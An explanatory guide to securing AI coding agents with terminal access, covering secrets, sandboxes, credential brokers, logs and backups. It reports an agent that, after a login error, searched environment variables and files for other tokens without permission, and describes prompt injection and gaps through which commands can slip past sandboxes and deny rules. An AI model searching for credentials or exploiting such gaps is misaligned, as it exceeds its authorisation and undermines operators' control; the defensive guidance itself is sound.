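# Operating AI agents with terminal access: secrets, logs, backups, kill switches and incident response

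## What an agent with terminal access can use, record and leave running

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it carry out actions in several steps. It has terminal access when that software can run shell commands, the typed instructions people use to start programs, change files or log in to other machines. Programmers use such agents mainly to write and repair code, but *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, also mentions writing documents and researching topics. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and answers for what it does. Much of the operator's work is familiar from system administration. The operator has to decide which passwords the agent can access, what it leaves behind in logs and backups, how to stop it, and what to do when it seems to have done something nobody asked for.

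### The parts, and the path of one command

Take a developer who opens a terminal window on her laptop, starts a coding agent in the folder of a web shop, and asks it to repair a failing test. (A test is a short program that checks whether another program gives the right result.)

The model in this agent reads and produces text, usually on a provider's servers, not on the laptop. The harness is the program that passes the model's requested actions to the computer and returns the results. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's system, a model that "uses a tool" only proposes the action, and other software has to execute it.

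A shell is a program that reads a line of text and starts the programs it names. Each running program, called a process, runs under a user account, which the operating system checks to decide which files the process may read or change. Remote services run outside the laptop and include the site that stores the company's code and the cloud provider that hosts the shop. They usually accept any request that carries valid proof of access, whether a person or a program sent it.

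In Anthropic's example, an agent asked to "fix the failing tests" runs the tests, reads the error, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows what happens inside one such step in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On the developer's laptop, the first step, running the tests, would go roughly as follows.

1. The harness sends the model her request, along with general instructions and a description of the available tools, among them a shell tool.
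2. The model returns a piece of structured text that names the shell tool, the command to run and the folder to run it in.
3. The harness decides whether to go ahead. *Code as Agent Harness* lists permission checks, policy rules, validation of the command's arguments and human approval among the possible gates.
4. The harness starts the command, and the operating system runs the test program as a process under the developer's account.
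5. The harness collects the output, adds it to the conversation, and sends the conversation back to the model, which either requests another command or gives its final answer.

Nothing in step 4 distinguishes the agent from the developer, because the process runs under her account and has her rights. In step 5, a password that appears once in some output can go to the model's provider many times, because Codex includes the earlier conversation in each new request until the harness condenses the history into a summary. The model doesn't always get the full output. In the hosted system that Xu and colleagues describe, the software cuts long output to a set length by dropping the middle.

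### Why a shell differs from a list of tools

A harness can offer the model tools that each do one thing. Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes separate Claude Code tools for reading a file, editing a file and searching file contents, as well as a Bash tool that runs shell commands. A narrow tool performs a known kind of action, so the harness can check the part that varies. For instance, in the mode where Claude Code asks before acting, its file-reading tool prompts the user when a path is outside the project folder.

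A shell command is much harder to check in this way, because it can start any program the account may run, and that program can open any file the account may read. Permission to run commands therefore covers all of those programs and files. Anthropic describes the agent's access to the terminal as "Any command you could run". The same breadth makes the shell useful. Xu and colleagues compare it with an earlier OpenAI tool that ran only Python, whereas the shell can also run programs in other languages or start a server.

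An operator can therefore infer very little from the number of tools an agent has. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) counts 34 tools in Google's Gemini CLI and 4 by default in OpenHands CLI, an open-source harness. The smallest system that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code and a single tool, the shell. Even so, its makers report results on a standard set of software repairs in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though the figures are self-reported and come from different models and dates.

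Lists of approved commands limit an agent's access less than they appear to. Anthropic gives `npm test` as an example of a trusted command that a user could allow without a prompt. This is sensible for the failing test, since the agent will run it repeatedly. But `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration file specifies, and the agent may edit the project, so the program behind the approved command can change from one run to the next.

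A sandbox sets a firmer limit by restricting which files, processes and network addresses a program can use, whatever command it runs. But operators need to know which tools it covers. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from other servers, which connect through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), have to enforce their own limits.

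*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) surveys OpenClaw and similar open-source personal assistants and finds a more general weakness of this sort. An operating system enforces its limits from a layer beneath the user's programs. In many of the assistants surveyed, the model, tools and file access shared one zone of trust, with no such layer between them. The survey left out coding agents because they tend to have tighter controls, so the finding does not carry over directly. Still, a coding agent that runs without a sandbox under the developer's own account seems little better protected in this respect.

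### What the agent can reach on the laptop

An agent's reach is every file, account, network address and service that its processes can use. Much of that reach comes from secrets, which are values that must stay confidential. A credential is a secret that proves identity or grants access to a service, and a token is a credential in the form of a string. Anyone who has a token can usually use it. A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits.

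The developer's laptop might hold the following.

| Item | Where the agent's processes find it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Named values that a process inherits from the process that started it, here her terminal | Any service whose password or key she stored there |
| Configuration files | Often a plain-text file in the project folder | The shop's database, a payment service |
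| SSH keys | A hidden folder in her home directory | Logins to servers, changes to the company's stored code |
| Cloud login | Files that the cloud provider's own program saved when she last logged in | Machines, storage and databases under her cloud account |
| Deployment token | An environment variable or a configuration file | Publication of a new version of the live shop |

Most of this is unrelated to the failing test and is there because the developer needs it on other days. The agent can get at it without breaking in anywhere. Anthropic's *Bash tool* documentation says the tool provides access to environment variables.

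How long a token lasts matters as well as its scope. A short-lived token typically expires after minutes or hours. A long-lived token works for months or years, or until somebody revokes it (makes it invalid). If the developer created the deployment token last year without an expiry date, someone who copies it from the laptop today could still use it to publish software next spring.

The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its current task needs. To repair the test, the agent needs the project folder, the test program and perhaps a site to download packages from, but not the deployment token.

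The rule is hard to apply to an agent, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its maker can declare its permissions once. An agent has only a request in ordinary language, and the next request may be different. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site where programmers keep code and discuss problems with it. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in the comment box. When the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent's privileges should change again. The developer with the failing test has the same difficulty because she doesn't know, when she types her request, whether the repair will need a new package or a look at a database.

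Dependable limits on what an agent can use have to be enforced outside the model, by the account's permissions, a sandbox or a credential broker. A credential broker is a service outside the agent's environment that adds the credential to an approved request, so the agent never holds it. Christodorescu and colleagues are sceptical of relying on the model to follow an instruction to use only what the task requires, because a model's behaviour is probabilistic. If a guard refuses improper access 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1 per cent.

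### What the session writes and what it leaves running

Even if the agent repairs the test in ten minutes, it leaves a transcript on the laptop, which is a stored record of the session's instructions, model output, commands and results. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stores transcripts as plain text, protected only by file permissions, and deletes them after 30 days by default. If a command printed a credential, the transcript contains it. Claude Code also keeps a history of the user's prompts and snapshots of files from before each edit.

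A transcript is one kind of log, a record that a program makes of events as they happen. The test program and any remote service the agent contacted may also write their own logs, which the harness can't control. Telemetry, by contrast, is measurements that a program sends to its maker or operator about how it is running. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, Claude Code's telemetry covers things like speed and reliability, contains no code or file paths, and can be turned off.

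Even with that switched off, the conversation still leaves the laptop, because the model needs it to work. The provider then keeps it for a retention period, the time before a log or backup is due for deletion. Anthropic's standard period is 30 days for commercial customers and five years for consumers who let the company use their data to improve its models.

A backup is a copy of files that someone keeps to restore them after a loss. If the laptop copies the developer's home folder to a company server every night, the backup includes the transcript, and deleting the original after 30 days does not delete the copy.

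Closing the terminal window may not end the agent's work. Claude Code has background sessions, each of which, in Anthropic's words, "keeps running without a terminal attached". An agent may also have started a small server for a test and never shut it down, or added a job to the operating system's scheduler. Anything it started on a remote service, such as a deployment, continues there. Claude Code can undo its own edits to files, but Anthropic states that this does not cover actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems.

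### Three sources of harm

Sometimes the agent gets the facts wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the company's internal log of incidents, describes a user who said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else. On the laptop, an agent might similarly empty a database it takes for a test copy when the configuration file points to the real one.

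An agent can also understand the task but exceed its authorisation to finish it. In another of Anthropic's cases, an agent met a login error and, without asking permission, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens that might work. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and considers it tricky to catch because it resembles reasonable problem-solving. The deployment token on the developer's laptop is the kind of credential such a search would find.

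The remaining source is an outsider. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or a file in a downloaded package, and the model follows them as if they came from the operator. Simon Willison (2026) writes on his weblog that he worries about this more than about accidental damage. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a blanket ban on following instructions found in files would not work well, because agents need some of them. A tool's documentation, for example, also comes from elsewhere and changes what the agent does. Harmful instructions differ in where they came from and how far they move the agent from its task.

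Anthropic also lists misaligned models, which pursue goals of their own, but wrote in the same post that it did not currently see this in practice. Operators can group this case with overstepping, because both appear as unauthorised actions and a transcript may not show the motive. Clearer instructions can prevent some mistakes but offer little protection against planted text. Limiting the agent's access helps in every case, because a confused, overeager or hijacked agent can't use a deployment token that isn't available to it.

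An operator therefore has four questions to answer before the agent starts. The first is what the agent has access to, which on this laptop is everything in the table. The second is what it writes, where the copies go, and whether anyone has redacted them (removed or masked the sensitive values). The third is how someone can stop it. This requires a kill switch, a mechanism outside the agent that halts its processes and ends its ability to act; closing the window is not enough. The fourth is what to do when somebody suspects that the agent has done something unintended. The immediate task then is containment, which means keeping the suspected incident from spreading during the investigation, preferably without destroying the records that would show what happened.

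## Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

The developer with the failing test can set up her laptop so that the agent's processes can't open her deployment token. This protects the token even when the model makes a mistake or follows planted text, whereas telling the agent to leave the token alone does not. The setup usually takes five steps: listing the secrets within reach, removing the ones the task doesn't need, isolating the agent, replacing long-lived tokens, and putting the remaining credentials behind a broker. Following this order saves work because a token already deleted from the laptop doesn't need a broker.

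### Why a written instruction does not enforce anything

Coding agents commonly read a file of standing instructions at the start of a session, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md. Suppose the developer adds a line telling the agent never to open `.env`, where the web shop keeps its database password. The model reads that line along with its other input, but the permissions on `.env` don't change, so any process running under her account can still open it.

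Anthropic's permissions documentation likewise states that such instructions affect what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows. Pirch and colleagues point out that security guidance in these files acts only through the model, so later text in the conversation can override it. Training has the same limit because, as Christodorescu and colleagues warn, a model's behaviour remains probabilistic.

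A secret can also leak when the agent follows the instruction. Suppose the agent runs the test, and the shop's code opens `.env` to connect to the database. The connection fails, and the error message prints the whole connection string, including the password. The password is now in the conversation and the transcript, even though the agent never opened the file. The instruction is still worth writing because it takes almost no effort and probably prevents some careless reads, but the operator should plan as though it might fail.

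### Listing the secrets in reach

The developer should list the secrets that the agent's processes can reach. She can check the names of the environment variables in the terminal that starts the agent, the project's configuration files, the hidden folders in her home directory and the logins that command-line programs have saved there. The list should also include the agent's own login. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* page says that Codex keeps its login in `auth.json` under the user's home directory or in the operating system's keychain. Plain-text credential files such as `auth.json` are common enough that software audits look for them.

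An agent can get into some systems without a secret. A database on the laptop may accept local connections without a password. Docker, a program that runs software in containers, accepts commands through a special file called a socket, and Anthropic warns that access to this socket effectively grants access to the whole host machine.

Each entry in the list of secrets should include the secret's name and location, what it gives access to, which tasks need it, when it expires and who can revoke it. The list should not include the secrets' values, because that would make it one more secret to protect. Compiling it by hand is better than asking the agent to do it, because whatever the agent prints goes to the model's provider and into the transcript.

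### Removing what the task does not need

Environment variables are the easiest place to start. The harness can pass the processes it starts fewer variables than it inherited. OpenAI's page describes a Codex setting for this, which lets the user start with no variables, a short core set or all of them, and then add or exclude variables by name. For the failing test, the program search path and the home directory's location might be enough.

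Codex can also filter environment variables by name. According to a post on a personal blog, *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026), it passes on every variable by default except those whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. OpenAI's page describes the same filter but doesn't state the default. Filtering by name can miss secrets and can also block variables that a tool needs. `DATABASE_URL` often holds a complete connection string, including the password, but its name contains none of the three words. Meanwhile, a tool that needs `GITHUB_TOKEN` stops working, and Vaughan reports that the user sees only an unexplained authentication failure. A list of permitted names seems safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a developer who forgets to permit a harmless variable will see an error and can add it, whereas forgetting to forbid a password causes no error that she would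 notice.

Removing secrets from the environment variables does not remove the ones saved in files. The cloud provider's command-line program, for instance, reads its saved login from her home directory regardless of what the variables contain.

In Claude Code, the developer can write a file deny rule that forbids reading `.env` or everything in a folder called `secrets`. The harness checks the rule when the model tries to open a file, so the model can't override it. However, a rule that applies only to the file-reading tool doesn't stop a shell command from opening the same file.

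Harness makers have narrowed this gap without closing it. Anthropic's permissions page says that its deny rules also cover file commands that Claude Code recognises in a shell command, such as `cat`, which prints a file. (Teaching slides from UT Austin still give `cat` as an example of a command that gets past such a rule, which suggests that such details date quickly.) The rules still don't cover a search through a whole folder that never names the file, or any script that opens files itself, such as the shop's own test program. WorkBuddy's *Permission Rules*, the documentation of another agent that runs shell commands, describes the same limit. Its rules against editing a file don't stop a short script from writing to it, and operating-system-level protection depends on the sandbox.

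Rules that match the text of commands have a related weakness. Anthropic says that a rule forbidding a program blocks the command as the model usually writes it but is not a security boundary, because a differently written command can start the same program.

The sandbox has the opposite gap. In Claude Code, blocking a path in the sandbox settings stops shell commands and the processes they start from opening it, but the built-in file-reading tool still can, because it runs outside the sandbox. The University of Vermont's page for its own users, *Claude Code permissions sandboxing*, presents the two controls together for this reason. Writing the deny rule and turning on the sandbox is probably the simplest arrangement. Claude Code adds its file deny rules to the sandbox's configuration, so one rule then covers both the file-reading tool and shell commands.

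Sometimes the test needs the values in `.env`, so blocking the file would break the test the agent is supposed to repair. The developer can instead give the agent a copy of the project in which `.env` points to a throwaway database of invented customers. The test can then run, and a leaked password would expose only invented data.

### Isolating the agent

Removal depends on the developer remembering every secret. Isolation reverses the burden by starting the agent somewhere that contains only what she puts there.

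The oldest method is to run the agent under a separate user account. The operating system then keeps the agent out of the developer's home folder, provided the folder's permissions deny access to other users. This takes little effort to set up, but both accounts share one machine, so the agent can still read any file that is open to all users. A separate account also does not by itself restrict the agent's network access.

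A container gives a group of processes their own view of the file system and usually their own network connection. The developer chooses which folders appear inside. If she shares only the web shop's folder, the agent's commands can't read her SSH keys. Containers share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core could let a process escape, but carelessness is the more likely problem. Sharing the entire home folder for convenience, or sharing the Docker socket, exposes most of what the container was meant to keep out.

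A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own operating system. It separates the agent from the host more firmly than a container does, but it takes more memory, starts more slowly and needs its own updates.

All three methods protect only what is outside the agent's environment. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* page warns that when Codex runs with its sandbox switched off inside a development container, a malicious project can send out anything available in that container, including Codex's own credentials. The container therefore protects the rest of the laptop, but not a deployment token stored inside it.

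The sandboxes built into coding agents are lighter and don't require maintaining a second system. They use operating system features to restrict individual commands and any processes they start. OpenAI says Codex's sandbox covers the commands Codex launches as well as its built-in file operations. Because the operating system enforces these restrictions, such a sandbox provides the lower layer that Pirch and colleagues found missing in many personal assistants.

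Larger installations can separate the agent from its tools. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform for running many agents that puts the agent's process and each tool server in separate containers. The platform puts a secret only into the container that needs it, typically the tool server's, and never into the agent's. The containers have separate files and processes and share only a local network connection, so the agent can query a database tool but can't read the file or variable that holds the database password.

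### The network allow-list

An operator can block an agent from sending a secret elsewhere even if the agent has managed to read it. A network allow-list lets the agent's commands contact only the addresses on the list.

Anthropic's sandbox documentation describes one way to build this. On Linux, a sandboxed command has no network connection and can communicate only with a proxy, a small relay program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the name of the host the command wants to reach against the list, which starts empty. When a command needs a new host, Claude Code normally asks the user, who can approve it for one session or permanently. To repair the test, the developer might approve only the site from which her project downloads its packages.

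The proxy also refuses names that lead to local addresses, except the laptop's own `localhost`. This helps protect secrets because, on machines rented from a cloud provider, a special local address often gives the machine's cloud credentials to any program that requests them.

OpenAI applies the same idea to its staff's use of Codex. *Running Codex safely* says the company allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

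Anthropic warns that a broad allow-list entry such as `github.com` can become a route for taking data out. Anyone can open an account there and receive files. By default, Anthropic's proxy also doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. It relies on the host name that the command supplies, and Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox might use this to reach a host outside the list. OpenAI likewise says its checks reduce the risk from deceptive name lookups but don't eliminate it. The list covers only commands. Claude Code's built-in tool for fetching web pages follows separate rules, and the conversation still goes to the model's provider.

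File and network restrictions depend on each other. Anthropic reasons that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out SSH keys, and that an agent with unrestricted file access could alter the system to gain network access later.

### Token lifetime and token scope

Some credentials have to stay because the task needs them. The operator can still make each one less useful to whoever copies it.

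A stolen copy of a token that is valid for 90 days is usable up to 8,640 times as long as a copy of one that is valid for 15 minutes. The ratio is the same if each token is copied at a random moment in its life, when an average of 45 days remain on the first and seven and a half minutes on the second. Revocation would shorten both periods, but somebody has to notice the theft first.

The ratio of 8,640 measures only how long a copied token works, not how much safer the short-lived token is. A program can do a lot in 15 minutes, and an intruder who can still read the place where new tokens arrive can take the next one. Short lifetimes help most against copies that turn up later in an old transcript or a backup.

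Whatever issues short-lived tokens needs a credential of its own, and if the agent can read that credential, the short lifetime achieves very little. In an example on OpenAI's configuration page, Codex runs a separate helper program that prints a fresh token for its model provider every five minutes. This adds little protection if the agent's own commands can run the helper or read what it relies on.

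A credential can last for as long as an agent is running instead of for a fixed time. Agyn gives every agent a new network identity when it starts and deletes that identity when the agent stops, which by default happens after five idle minutes. Anthropic's Remote Control, which lets a user steer a session on her own machine from a web page, connects using several short-lived credentials, each with a single purpose and its own expiry.

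Narrow purpose is a separate matter from short life, and operators who attend only to expiry dates can miss it. A token that permits its holder to delete the shop's database can do so in the first second of its 15 minutes. A 90-day token that can only read the list of published packages would do hardly any harm in the wrong hands. Scope limits what can happen, and lifetime limits when. (A stored token also figures in the PocketOS accident, one of the reported cases of deleted data.)

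For the failing test, a suitable token would let the agent read one repository (a project's stored code and its history) and add changes to one branch (a separate line of changes not yet merged into the live version). Not every service offers permissions this specific. If a service offers only full access or none, the operator has to limit the agent's access some other way.

### How a credential broker handles one request

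A broker can supply the secret, for example when the agent has repaired the test and needs to upload the change to the site that stores the company's code.

1. The agent's command sends a request to the broker. It names the service and the action, here adding changes to the branch `fix-test`. It contains no credential, or at most a meaningless placeholder.
2. The broker establishes who is asking. It should not rely on anything the model writes, since planted text could make the model claim to be someone else. In Agyn the platform issues each agent a certificate at the start, and the connection itself proves the identity before any application code runs.
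3. The broker consults its policy on whether this agent may do this to this service. If no rule permits the action, it refuses.
4. The broker takes the credential from its own store, adds it to the request and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
5. The service checks the credential, carries out the action and replies.
6. The broker removes any secrets from the reply, for example a token that the service repeats in an error message, and passes the rest to the agent.

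Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a broker of this kind in the hosted version of Claude Code. A proxy checks that the agent is uploading only to the configured branch, then attaches the authentication token and sends the request to GitHub.

Claude Code's local sandbox has a setting that masks credentials. A command that reads `GH_TOKEN`, an environment variable holding a GitHub token, gets a placeholder that is valid for one session only. When the command contacts an approved host, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token. The request succeeds even though neither the command nor anything it logs ever contains the real token.

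To make the swap, the proxy has to decrypt the request, which requires another setting that Anthropic calls experimental. Without it, the placeholder reaches the service unchanged and the login fails, but no secret is exposed. Amazon's cloud requires an extra step because programs use their secret key to sign each request instead of sending the key itself. A signature made with the placeholder would be invalid, so the proxy recognises these requests and signs them again with the real key.

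If the user doesn't specify which hosts may receive a masked credential, the proxy inserts it into requests to every host on the allow-list, so a loose list weakens the protection. The user can also mask only part of a file by describing what the secret looks like, but if nothing in the file matches the description, the real file stays readable by default. On macOS, the sandbox normally prevents this by blocking the file entirely, but tools that log in with that file then stop working.

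Masking hides the credential and restricts where it goes. Anthropic's proxy for GitHub also restricts what the agent may do there, by checking the branch. An operator choosing a broker should find out which of these it does, because hiding a token does not narrow its scope. The operator should also check step 6, because Anthropic's account of masking concerns outgoing requests. If a service issued a new token in its reply, the agent would see it unless something removed it first.

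The evidence for full brokering platforms is weaker than their designs suggest. Benkovich and Valkov, who built Agyn, conclude that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or reach unauthorised services on the platform. However, their evaluation only compares Agyn's features with those of four other platforms. It does not test Agyn against attacks, as researchers have done with a credential vault. The design reasoning is sound, but a table of features is not enough to show that leaks and unauthorised access are impossible.

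### What a broker leaves unsolved

An agent that never sees the deployment token can still deploy. If the policy allows it to publish new versions of the shop, the broker will add the credential and forward the request, even if the new version is broken or contains an outsider's code.

Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program with legitimate authority, and someone with less authority gets it to act on their behalf. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation using *T*(*q*), the smallest set of actions that would fulfil a user's request *q*. The agent commits a privilege escalation whenever it takes an action outside *T*(*q*), even if its credentials allow it. For the failing test, *T*(*q*) might contain reading some files, running the test, editing a file and uploading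 to one branch. Publishing the shop falls outside *T*(*q*) even when the deployment token is valid and the broker would permit its use.

A perfect broker would permit only *T*(*q*). Ji and colleagues acknowledge that *T*(*q*) is usually not known in advance, so real policies approximate it. Theirs labels each tool and data source with security attributes and tracks how information moves between them, so a rule can block an action, or require the user's approval, based on where the information behind it came from. They report that no attack succeeded in their protection tests. However, their model assumes that agents overstep only when hostile input prompts them to. It doesn't cover an overeager agent like the one in Anthropic's incident log, which looked for another token.

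Human approval is the usual final safeguard for actions that nobody can undo. According to OpenAI's page on approvals, Codex always asks before it calls an external tool whose maker has labelled it destructive. This only works if the maker labels the tool honestly. For the web shop, it is cleaner to give the broker no rule that lets this agent deploy, so that the developer publishes the repaired version herself.

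### What the makers' defaults provide

Products differ in how much of this they provide by default. The table compares Claude Code with the local and hosted versions of Codex, as their makers documented them in 2026. Vaughan is the source for the default filter on variable names.

| | Claude Code (October 2026) | Codex on the user's computer (June 2026) | Codex cloud (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
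| Sandbox for commands | Off until the user turns it on | On | Commands run in containers that OpenAI manages |
| Where commands may write | Wherever the account may; with the sandbox on, the project folder and a temporary folder | The project folder and temporary folders | Inside the container |
| Network for commands | The account's normal access; with the sandbox on, only hosts that somebody has approved | Off | On during setup, off while the agent works |
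| Secrets in the environment | Commands receive them unless the user lists them for removal | Codex withholds variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in the name | Available during setup, removed before the agent starts |

Claude Code's defaults rely more on the user. In Manual mode, it asks before editing files or running most commands, but it runs a built-in set of reading commands, including `cat`, without asking. Even with the sandbox on, commands can still read almost the entire computer, including credential files. Anthropic says there is no built-in list of credentials to block, so the user has to name each one.

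Codex on the laptop restricts the agent by default and asks for approval when the agent tries to go beyond those limits. With the network off, a command that reads a key can't send it anywhere directly, but its output still goes to the model. The hosted version goes furthest because it removes the secrets before the model starts work. That protection fails if the setup script copied a secret into a file that remains afterwards.

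According to WorkBuddy's undated documentation, its operating-system protection also depends on the sandbox, so operators need to check whether the sandbox is on.

Defaults also determine what happens when a safeguard fails. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may retry it outside, subject to whatever approval the current mode requires. A separate setting turns off each behaviour, and an organisation can impose both settings on all its developers. Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by asking the agent to run a harmless command that should fail. Typing the same command oneself usually doesn't test the sandbox, because commands the user types normally run outside it.

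A downloaded project may bring its own settings, so it also matters who can change them. Codex ignores project settings that would redirect credentials, and Claude Code ignores those that would turn off file isolation or authorise its proxy to send out a real credential. A project can still apply some other Claude Code settings that weaken the sandbox, unless an administrator has made the sandbox compulsory.

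### What the protection costs

The main drawback of the sandbox is that some tools stop working. Anthropic's list of problems includes several that the developer would meet within a day. Docker doesn't run inside the sandbox. Most database programs can't connect, even to an approved host, because they ignore the proxy. On macOS, uploading code over SSH fails, and some cloud providers' command-line tools may reject encrypted connections.

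The quick fix for each problem is to exempt the program from the sandbox, but that gives the program the developer's full access again. Exempting a script in the project folder is especially risky, because the agent can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox. Anthropic advises allowing one more folder or host instead, where that is enough. Many sandboxes probably weaken because people in a hurry add one reasonable exemption after another.

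Sandboxing also adds some convenience. Anthropic's *Claude Code sandboxing* reports that it cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's internal use, since commands inside the boundary no longer needed individual approval. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the drop in prompts doesn't show how many leaks were prevented. Still, a developer who faces a handful of prompts a day will presumably read them more carefully than one who faces dozens.

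A single developer repairing tests on a laptop can set up a cleaned environment, a few deny rules, a sandbox and a narrow token in perhaps an afternoon, and these remove most of the entries on her list. A full broker is harder to justify in her case. Agyn, for example, runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, which somebody has to operate. A broker becomes easier to justify when agents work unattended, when many share the same services, or when a single credential could destroy data the company can't replace.

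## Controlling what reaches logs and backups

A sandbox and a broker reduce the number of secrets an agent can print, but an operator should expect one to get through eventually. A single error message can leak one, as when the failing test prints the web shop's database password. Within seconds the password is in several places, and by the next morning it has spread to others, including some the developer can't reach.

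### Where one printed password goes

The password appears first in the terminal window. Terminal programs keep recent output so that the user can scroll back, and some save it to disk. The shell's history file stores the commands people type, not their output, so it would contain the password only if someone had typed it as part of a command.

The harness then sends the output to the model's provider as part of the conversation and writes it to the transcript. Anthropic says Claude Code's transcripts also hold file contents and pasted text.

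Claude Code's own telemetry is a smaller risk, but many companies also collect telemetry from their staff's software and forward it, with other logs, to a central store. If the company has configured that system to include command output, the password goes there too. The nightly backup copies the transcript, and if the transcript is in a synchronised folder, it also reaches the developer's other devices.

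| Copy | Who can read it | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal output and history | Anyone at her unlocked laptop; any process under her account, if the terminal saves output to disk | The developer |
| Request to the model provider | The provider's automated systems and, in some cases, its authorised staff | Mostly the provider, on its own schedule |
| Local transcript | Any process under her account; the laptop's administrators | The developer, or the harness when the retention period ends |
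| Company telemetry and central log store | Security and support staff, perhaps also an outside host | The store's administrators |
| Backup | Whoever can restore her files | Backup administrators, unless a lock prevents it |
| Synchronised folder | Everyone who shares the folder | The developer, though the service may keep old versions for a while |

The next agent session also runs under the developer's account, so unless a sandbox or deny rule blocks access, it can open yesterday's transcript and find a password that she has since removed from `.env`.

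A company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan may have one more copy. Since August 2026, its compliance staff have been able to retrieve server-hosted transcripts of Claude Code sessions, though Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes the feature as a beta. The transcripts include prompts, responses and the content of calls to web and MCP tools. Anthropic doesn't list shell output, but the password would be there if the model repeated it in a reply. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default storage period of six years, so much of a session's text could stay on a server until 2032, even if the session disappears from the laptop after 30 days.

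### Keeping the secret out of the record

The simplest control is to avoid printing the password. The developer can change the shop's code so that the error message includes the database's name but not the password. To check whether a variable has a value, the agent can run a command that prints "set" or "not set". If Claude Code's sandbox masks the credential, an error message that includes it will show only the placeholder.

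The operator then decides which fields to record, and official and professional guidance agrees closely that secrets should be left out. The UK Home Office tells its engineers not to log session tokens, API keys or application secrets. It also warns against logging them by accident inside a larger object, as the web shop would if its code wrote all its settings to the log whenever a connection failed. *MID-084*, a recommendation from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, gives the example of a login, where the log should show which user tried to sign in and from which address, but not the password.

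Version 4 of the verification standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on secure software, forbids logging credentials and allows session tokens in logs only in hashed form. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of a value. It lets an investigator see that two log entries involved the same token without learning the token. This works for long random tokens but is much weaker for passwords that people make up, because someone who obtains the log can hash millions of likely passwords and look for a match.

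Choosing which fields to log is harder for a shell than for a login form, because the useful field is often the command itself, which can contain a secret. Recording only the program's name and whether it succeeded is safe but gives an investigator little information.

### Redaction and its limits

A redaction filter searches text for secrets and masks them. It should run before anything writes the text to disk. If the harness writes the transcript first and the filter runs an hour later, a backup or log forwarder may already have copied the unredacted text.

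The filter's position also determines which copies it protects. A filter between the command and the conversation protects the provider's copy, the transcript and everything made from them, but it may remove text that the agent needs. A filter at the entrance to the central log store protects only that store.

Suppose a filter has a 95 per cent chance of catching each secret, independently of the others, and a month of sessions prints 40 secrets. The chance that it catches all 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent, so there is about an 87 per cent chance that it misses at least one. On average it misses two. To bring the chance of any miss below 5 per cent, it would have to catch about 99.87 per cent of secrets.

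In practice, a filter's misses are rarely independent. If all 40 are the same database password in the same error message, the filter will probably catch all of them or none. The chance of a leak is then closer to 5 per cent, but a leak would put the password in the log 40 times.

Most filters look for patterns. Many services issue tokens with a fixed opening and length, which a filter can find easily, but a database password such as a pet's name followed by a year looks like ordinary text. A filter can catch that password by searching for the exact values on the developer's list of secrets. However, the filter then has to hold all those secrets itself, and it still misses a password that some program has encoded or split across two lines. A broader pattern that masks every long random string will also mask the identifiers of code changes, which an investigator would want.

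When a Claude Code user agrees to share a session after a satisfaction survey, the software redacts known patterns of API keys and tokens before uploading the transcript. Anthropic states that source code, file contents and the rest of the conversation are uploaded unchanged, and that it keeps the transcript for up to six months. A filter like this might well miss the shop's connection string.

### Readers, backups and retention

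Once text has reached the disk, the operator can still limit who reads it and how long it is kept. The developer can add the transcript folder to the deny rules and the sandbox settings so that later agent sessions can't access it. Claude Code also stores its memory files (notes carried from one session to the next) under that folder, so a rule for the whole folder may also block the agent from using those notes. People who maintain the servers rarely need to read command output in the central store, so a separate role for the few who do is usually worthwhile.

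The folder should also stay out of general backups. Suppose a log containing a secret is deleted after 30 days, and the company keeps each nightly backup for 90 days. The last backup to include the log runs just before day 30 and expires around day 120, so the secret survives for about 120 days. Deleting the log after 7 days would reduce that only to about 97 days, while excluding it from backups would reduce it to 30.

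Claude Code can keep transcripts for longer than the 30 days. The tech news site dev.ua, relaying a report by The Register, writes that the deletion runs when the program starts, so a laptop on which nobody opens Claude Code would keep its transcripts. According to Anthropic, the deletion also doesn't run in sessions started in a stripped-down mode, and it pauses if Claude Code can't safely work out the retention period from its settings. Anthropic also says that transcripts of sessions from its desktop app are normally kept regardless of age unless the user sets a separate limit.

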